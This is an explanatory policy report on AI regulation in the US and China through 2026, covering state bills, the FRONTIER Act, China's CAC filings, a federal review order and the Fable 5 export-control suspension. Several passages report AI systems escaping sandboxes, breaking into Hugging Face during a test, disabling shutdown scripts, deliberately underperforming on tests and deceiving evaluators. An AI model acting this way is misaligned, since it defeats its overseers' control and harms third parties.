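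OpenAI's position shifted further on 21 August, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This rule would affect development as well as release, which nothing in SB 53 now does. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane also wants the national law to include a pause mechanism, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

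### The fight over pre-emption

Congress can override state laws by passing its own law on the same subject, which is known as pre-emption. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium* describes his aim as giving the United States an edge over adversaries such as China. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That figure exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. But Republican senators as hostile to China as Cruz, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, had led the resistance. They wanted to protect children and consumers, and did not accept competition with China as a reason to give that up.

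The administration then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and put some broadband funding at risk for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and several of its steps had stalled by the following spring, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Pressure on individual states had more effect. Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination with a weaker one in May 2026, while Musk's company and the Justice Department were suing over it. No court had ruled on either suit by then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

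Utah's HB 286 is a closer test of how officials treat frontier safety rules. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as SB 53 does. A Republican wrote the bill, and it passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate. Publishing a plan would have added little or no time to a release, so the likely delay does not explain the opposition. The quoted lines do not mention China either, and the administration's general dislike of state rules may be enough to explain its position.

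The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and because it concerns how quickly American businesses use AI, it is little evidence of how quickly developers build frontier models.

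### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. More than 200 state lawmakers protested. The two sponsors narrowed the pre-emption and in July introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duty, each of which includes those below it:

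| Level | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
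| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Give a licensed independent verifier continuous access |

None of these duties requires a developer to wait for permission. The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and continuously checks the company's safeguards while work goes on. But if it concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a fresh finding. One of each in succession would stop a model for up to 135 days (about four and a half months), most of America's lead of roughly six months. The lead would shrink by less than that if the order covered a single model and the company's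 other projects continued.

On paper the act would cover Chinese companies too, since it applies to any developer in "interstate or foreign commerce". The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may let many of them off. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives:

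6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about 3% of the threshold. Newer Chinese models are larger, and some may exceed it. But the act would let officials only raise the threshold, not lower it to cover an efficient rival. SB 53 and the failed Utah bill use the same 10²⁶ figure. A rule written for the whole market could therefore bind mainly American companies, as those who make the race argument predict, although the duties would be light.

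The FRONTIER Act's sponsors used competition as a reason to pass it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Lori Trahan promised protection "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". *What They're Saying*, published by Trahan's office, quoted praise from nine organisations, mostly research and advocacy groups, and none was an AI developer. OpenAI had said many provisions of the earlier draft deserved support, but its September appeal to Congress did not endorse a particular federal bill.

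In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act with "floor pre-emption", which would allow any state law more protective than the federal one. The original would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

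*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. A floor would also give the companies less of what they wanted, because California could still add requirements. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the trade association's president, Matt Schruers, as saying the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not".

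Other bills would slow development much more. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal safety agency, however long that took. The race argument is aimed at development rules like this one. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would instead require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

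### Why OpenAI changed its position

Anthropic had favoured some binding rules since 2024, so OpenAI's move needs more explaining. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI had reconsidered bills it had not endorsed before because of "the recent jump in capabilities". In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and in August the company asked California to require monitoring aimed at this kind of incident. The break-in could explain that request, but the blueprint with its compulsory evaluations came out in early June, more than a month before the break-in. Fear about what new models could do in cyberattacks was already widespread by then, so concern over capabilities may explain the blueprint.

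OpenAI has been more consistent about wanting a single set of rules. It asked for federal rules in 2024, relief from state laws in 2025, and a national law in 2026. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) calls the current strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until Congress adopts the shared version. He also warns states against adding their own provisions. A company that expected Congress to do nothing might oppose every state law, but after California, New York and Illinois had acted, supporting a uniform version was the better way to avoid fifty different laws. This explains why OpenAI supported the existing laws, but not why it asked a month later for SB 53 to be made stricter than the others.

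Critics suspect that large companies want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff and monitoring would create a "moat" around established developers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, well-resourced laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list. Yet SB 53 requires a safety framework only from companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and OpenAI wants federal requirements to cover only a handful of laboratories. A start-up below that revenue threshold that trained a frontier model would still have to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents. The moat argument is stronger for a company about to cross the threshold, which would face the full cost just as it began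 to compete with the leaders, a situation Khan compares to a tollbooth.

OpenAI also had reasons to look responsible. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that reports of rogue agents were still coming out. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from earlier in the year in which 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. OpenAI's preference for a single set of rules best explains what it has wanted throughout. Its request for stricter monitoring fits better with concern about incidents or a need to be seen responding to them, but its public statements don't show which.

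OpenAI was still worried about Chinese competition. Lehane told The Next Web that open models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind, and that "really superior models" would be needed to fend them off. A year earlier, OpenAI had cited competition as a reason to spare American companies from state rules. It now wanted binding national rules, even though Chinese developers were at least as close as before. This counts against the claim that rivalry with China by itself makes a developer refuse regulation. The claim is more plausible for rules that delay releases. When OpenAI proposed compulsory testing by CAISI in June, it wanted a deadline after which it could release the model anyway.

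## China's own rules and the speed of Chinese developers

Before a Chinese company can open a chatbot to the public in China, officials test the model and can keep demanding changes until they are satisfied. They face no deadline like the one OpenAI proposed. China issued these rules in July 2023, three months before Biden signed his AI order. When David Sacks attacked that order in January 2025, he wrote that China obviously would not hamstring its own AI companies, though the Chinese system was already about a year and a half old. But Beijing mainly wanted to control what chatbots say, while Biden's order also dealt with dangers such as biological weapons.

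### From filing to launch

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China and require its output to reflect "core socialist values". Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Such services include nearly every public chatbot and image generator.

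*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, reconstructs the actual procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A developer first submits an algorithm filing, which includes a description of the algorithm and a self-assessment. China created this step in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos, and let companies complete it up to ten working days after launch. The lawyers regarded it as largely a formality.

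Public-facing generative models then need a second, much harder filing. The developer submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the CAC's provincial office accounts for testing the model. If officials don't like the answers, the developer trains the model further and the officials test it again. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced the testing, and all the insiders agreed that content was the testers' main concern. The lawyers contradicted one another on other points, such as whether provincial offices run tests or just forward documents to Beijing, and the procedure kept changing.

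Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many companies only have to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The interviews support Sheehan's view. A company can't formally fail, but it can spend a long time repeatedly testing and adjusting its model while the product stays offline.

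The standards committee TC260 sets the technical tests. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the committee's document TC260-003, under which a developer samples 4,000 items from each collection of training data and must discard the collection if more than 5% of them contain "illegal and negative" information. The sample is the same size for a million documents or a billion, so the check costs little compared with training a frontier model. Developers must also suspend users who repeatedly try to provoke forbidden answers.

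### How long approval takes

The first eight models reached the public in August 2023. By the end of October 2026 the total had risen to 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest announcement of completed filings. Together with the 2024 figures in Digital Policy Alert's *Chinese Cyberspace Administration registration of generative AI services*, this gives the following rates:

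| Period | New services approved | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August to December 2023 | 64 | 14 |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 |
| January 2025 to August 2026 | 810 | 41 |
| September and October 2026 | 133 | 67 |

The CAC now approves services almost five times as fast as in 2023, but each company may not be waiting less, because applications may have grown just as fast. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the harder procedure to high-risk models. The CAC publishes only successful filings. The Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in May 2024 and found that about 45% had completed the process. However, academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

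The regulator, the CAC, gives no waiting times in its announcements, so the available estimates come from companies that advise businesses. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates three to six months for the generative AI filing and two to five months or more for the algorithm filing. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* gives only 40 working days, about two months, for the algorithm filing. Three to six months is plausible for the generative AI filing, the harder of the two, but it is an unverified estimate.

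The wait delays only the public launch of models in mainland China. If it also delayed their development, a wait that long would make up half or more of the typical lag of Chinese models behind the American frontier.

### What the rules leave out

The Measures exclude research, development and internal use, as long as the company does not offer the service to the public in mainland China. For each activity, the position is roughly this:

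| Activity | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use | No approval |
| A service offered only abroad | No approval |
| A service sold only to businesses | Unclear, since officials may treat some as public |
| Publishing open weights | Apparently no approval |
| A public service using a model the company built, altered or hosts itself | The full filing |
| A public app that calls on an approved model | Registration with the CAC's local office |

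Some regulation applies to training. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that once a company offers a public service, regulators can inspect the data and algorithms behind it. A developer that hopes to sell its chatbot in China therefore has to follow the data rules from the start. But it does not need permission to begin a training run or to use an unapproved model internally. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch abroad first while they wait for a decision from Chinese regulators.

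These rules are written for whoever runs a service, which makes them hard to apply to open weights. According to Zhao, a developer that only publishes the weights may not count as a provider. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* says that a company must complete the full filing if it deploys a model independently, so a Chinese business that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded open model must do the filing itself. The CAC can hold that business to account, but not people who run the same weights abroad.

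Beijing has so far tolerated this gap. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* concludes that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that he also warned about AI's dangers in the same speech. The following month, K3 bypassed a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, at the UK AI Security Institute. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in September, and by the end of October China had introduced new export controls on AI. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing- and Singapore-based research group Concordia AI, judged that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

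The data rules do affect open models. Wong and Fedasiuk report that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 4 June 1989, and that models run locally still repeat official positions after researchers remove the basic filters. The censorship is built into the weights, so users abroad download it too. But it doesn't stop a model from helping someone write code to attack a computer network.

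### A framework that names frontier risks

The risks that worry American safety researchers appear much more clearly in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the committee published on 14 September under the CAC's guidance. It warns that models may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did worse on a task because they recognised it as a test, and models that broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last case closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

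The preface to the framework also says that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps build a better one. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control. A later passage warns that an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to carry out a cyberattack. The 2024 version concentrated on technical flaws and misuse, and the 2025 version added wider effects on jobs and ethics.

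TC260 cannot punish developers who ignore the framework. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, explained in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is voluntary but that regulators can use it to judge companies. Zhao points out that it recommends that developers check safety during training but gives outside evaluators no legal right to enter the company and watch. Its principles also make AI development the first priority and call for regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies may make mistakes without the usual penalties.

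Even so, developers can find that they need to follow a voluntary TC260 document in practice. A Chinese standard on generative AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists supporting the CAC's filing and testing work among its purposes. A developer that wants approval therefore has a strong reason to follow it. Developers could come to treat parts of the new framework the same way if officials began to ask about shutdown or deception during filing, but there is no sign yet that officials would delay a launch over either.

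Binding rules on AI agents may come sooner. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would be the world's first. Unlike general guidance, a standard with a required test could delay a release, although much would depend on who did the testing.

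### Who would do the testing

China has no close equivalent of CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025, represents China alongside them. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association as a network of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. It mainly speaks for China abroad and advises the government at home, and as of mid-2025 it did not test frontier models.

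The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry have all run safety evaluations, including some on whether a model could help a user make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

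Chinese officials admit that the country lacks testing capacity. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the CAC, says China still needs better tests for poisoned training data (data that an attacker has tampered with), better tests for hidden backdoors in open-source components, and routine professional evaluation of safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that the science of measuring AI safety is immature everywhere, and that China will need good evaluations if it wants safer frontier models without heavy-handed regulation.

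The CAC's experience doesn't transfer easily to testing for catastrophic risks, which matters to the race argument. Its testers have handled more than a thousand services, but mostly by looking for forbidden content, which they can recognise by reading a model's answers. To find out whether a model can break into a network, they would need specialists, secure equipment and much more time per model. China could therefore face a long queue if it started to test seriously for catastrophic risks, even with a very busy approval system already in place.

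### Rules or chips

Chinese developers were slow to follow OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, five years after the government launched a national AI plan. Many Chinese laboratories then built their first models on Meta's open model, Llama. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes the late start to heavy regulation, since the first eight approved models reached the public only in August 2023.

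The dates support only part of that explanation. Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a limited number of users in March 2023 and to everyone at the end of August. Regulation may account for up to five of the nine months between ChatGPT and the public launch of Ernie Bot. It can't account for the first four, when Baidu had no finished product to submit and the government had not yet published a draft of the Measures. Fear of censorship may have discouraged Chinese companies from building chatbots before then, but they may also have failed to see how useful chatbots would be.

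After 2023 the approval system grew, and Chinese developers kept pace with American ones. In November 2024 DeepSeek announced that its R1-Lite model had solved 52.5% of a set of advanced mathematics problems, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview, released about two months earlier. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) reports the result and describes Beijing's approach at the time as fairly hands-off. A single test is weak evidence of overall ability, but Epoch's broader index also shows no lasting increase in the Chinese lag since 2023. The index has no baseline from before the rules, so it can't show how large the lag would have been without them.

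A shortage of advanced chips is the main rival explanation for the lag that remains. The United States began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022, ten months before the Measures took effect, so comparing the years before and after 2023 can't separate the two causes. But the rules don't cover downloadable models. If the filing process were the main cause, Chinese models would be late as public services at home but roughly level with American ones as downloads. Instead, GLM-5.2 was four to six months behind when CAISI tested the downloaded weights. The chip shortage is a more plausible explanation because it affects every stage, including the training and research that the rules don't cover.

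This reasoning may not hold, because a developer might hold back its weights until its own chatbot is approved so that it can launch both together. The paperwork would then delay the release of the weights too. Ruling this out would require knowing when each company finished training its model, which companies rarely disclose.

The launch of Kimi K3 shows the chip shortage more directly. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled the model, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. The service was already open to the public, so approval was not the obstacle. A developer that can't serve paying users also has less money for training, although it is unclear how much this will delay the next model.

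China's chip shortage is partly Beijing's own policy choice, made for industrial reasons rather than for safety. In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, Kendra Schaefer connects Beijing's hard line on imports of Nvidia chips with its tighter regulations and its willingness to slow model releases. In her view, all three make sense for a government that expects the contest to last a decade and to be decided by which country's technology the developing world adopts. Such a government can accept a delay of some months now if it leaves China less dependent on American suppliers.

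The chip shortage probably slows Chinese developers much more than the filing rules do. But China has never required a frontier developer to pause training or wait for a full test of dangerous capabilities, so the evidence doesn't show that strict safety rules would be harmless.

### How rivalry affects Beijing's rules

Competition seems to have softened the Chinese rules at first. In April 2023, when Chinese companies were rushing to respond to ChatGPT, the government published a strict draft of the Measures. The final version, published in July, was more lenient. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing of large models and reduce companies' costs. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a later revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI without adding any legal requirements. Singer and colleagues see the safety association as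 a way to join international discussions without binding domestic developers to rules that might make them less competitive. Officials also wanted AI to help a slowing economy, so none of this proves that they were thinking of the United States.

American officials cite Chinese competition as a reason to avoid rules, but Chinese officials tend to cite American behaviour as a danger in itself. The new framework lists export controls among the safety risks of AI, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. His argument could support tighter rules on Chinese developers, but it could equally support a rush to build Chinese models for cyber defence.

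China has not accepted the American case for slowing down. When reporters asked about it, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China gives equal weight to development and security, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he wants the United Nations to take the leading role. Zhao notes that Amodei's pacing proposal came with measures to keep chips and American methods from China, so Beijing will see it partly as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

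Chinese developers use American caution to sell their own models. They promote open weights partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and modify them for defensive work. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, after finding that more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the job. But American companies placed those restrictions on their own products, and might do so with or without a safety law. The restrictions lost them sales but did not slow any research.

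Beijing has been tightening its rules since the spring of 2026, through the policy on agents, the planned mandatory standard and the new export controls. It did so while Chinese developers were closer to the American frontier than they had been after ChatGPT, and while competition was at least as intense. In his July speech, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes at length, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI, has an interest in finding such signals. But the new policies exist regardless of its motives, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim that China would never regulate its own companies during an AI race.

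## The 2026 review order and two delayed releases

The United States tightened its oversight in the same months as China. On his first day in office, Trump had rescinded Biden's AI order, including its requirement that developers submit safety tests to the government. But in April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems and applications without human help. Anthropic shared the model with 50 organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software. When it wanted to add another 70, the White House objected, partly on national security grounds.

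On 5 May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it had since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that developers agreed to supply models with few or no safeguards. A group from several agencies would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

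The agreements were voluntary, and the government did not publish their terms or say what it would do about a bad result. DeepLearning.AI still objected that compulsory testing would disadvantage American developers against foreign ones. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier policy of beating China by innovating quickly without guardrails. Chinese competition had not eased since, so Mythos probably changed officials' minds.

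### From 90 days to 30

The White House was also drafting an executive order on testing. Under the May draft, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", although the draft ruled out mandatory licensing. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, some people in the industry wanted the limit cut to 14 days.

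Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony, but he called it off that day. According to PYMNTS, he told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, and Fortune (2026) describes his call as part of a last-ditch campaign against the order. Semafor reports that the campaign also reached officials at the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff, and that OpenAI supported the order. Musk publicly denied pressing the administration to shelve the order.

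Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical text as Executive Order 14409. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, finds that the signed version cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30. BGR notes that it also gave the Commerce Secretary a say in designing the review.

The 60-day cut equals about a third of America's six-month lead. It is the most specific rule change that anyone can connect with the race argument, though the connection is uncertain. One of Axios's sources said the main reason for the postponement was that Trump "just hates regulation", and companies had commercial reasons to want a shorter review regardless of what China was doing. The race argument also did not stop the order, since Trump accepted a review of up to 30 days less than two weeks after calling the plan a threat to the American lead.

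The published text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not the release to the public. If a developer gave officials the full 30 days and then let partners use the model for another 30, the public would wait 60 days from the day the government first had access. But the review might add no delay if officials tested the model while the company finished its own checks. The 30 days is a maximum under a voluntary arrangement, so it does not establish how long a release would be delayed.

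Section 3 of the order, which creates the review, states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged, including the Commerce Department's power to restrict exports. The department used that power against an AI model ten days later.

### What the agencies delivered in August

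The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework and a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it.

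On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies that were not invited had to guess at the rules. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the secrecy "baffling". The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

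Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. This avoids testing a model that the developer is about to change, but it puts the review at the end of the process, when every extra day can delay the launch. Testers who started with earlier versions could do more of their work while the company was still preparing the model.

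One reported rule could affect research as well as sales. During the 30-day review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean that a company's own staff might lose some access to the model while officials tested it. If she is right, the review would slow internal use, including work on the next model. But the executive order asks for protection against insider risks tied to the government's access, so the limit may apply only to the copy under review. Which reading is correct matters more to the pace of development than whether the review takes 20 days or 30, but it can't be settled without the unpublished text.

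The framework excludes open models, explicitly placing no restrictions on them after release, so it does not cover most of the strongest Chinese models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, says that a system of voluntary cooperation "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Limits on the use of Chinese models would have to come through other measures, such as procurement rules or the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign companies.

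Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exclusion could help Chinese open-source companies. But it also applies to American open models, and some companies that make them told Nolan that they might lose customers to closed models that seemed to have government approval. The framework may therefore slow American closed models and hurt the reputation of open ones. Without the framework's text or any sales figures, nobody can say which effect is larger.

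### Nineteen days without Fable 5

While the agencies were still designing the framework, the government intervened in the release of two sets of models:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on public sale, and a few security partners get Mythos 5 | |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdraws both models | OpenAI is already discussing its release plans with officials |
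| 25 June | | News emerges that officials want a limited release |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | A preview opens to about 20 approved organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
| 7 July | | OpenAI announces the date of the public launch |
| 9 July | | The public launch takes place |

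Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. The Commerce Department issued a directive after officials learned of a reported way to bypass one of those safeguards. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic received it at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for every customer.

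The legal basis was export control, which usually stops goods and technology from leaving the country. American law can also treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

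Anthropic complied, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this cooperation did not prevent the suspension three days after release.

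Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is fair, the withdrawal led Anthropic to fix a specific weakness in safeguards that were already good, but made the product slightly less useful.

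Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also obtained promises from Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three from his letter: the company would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that the department's export bureau had revised its estimate of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic offered more than he listed, including early access to its most capable models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research.

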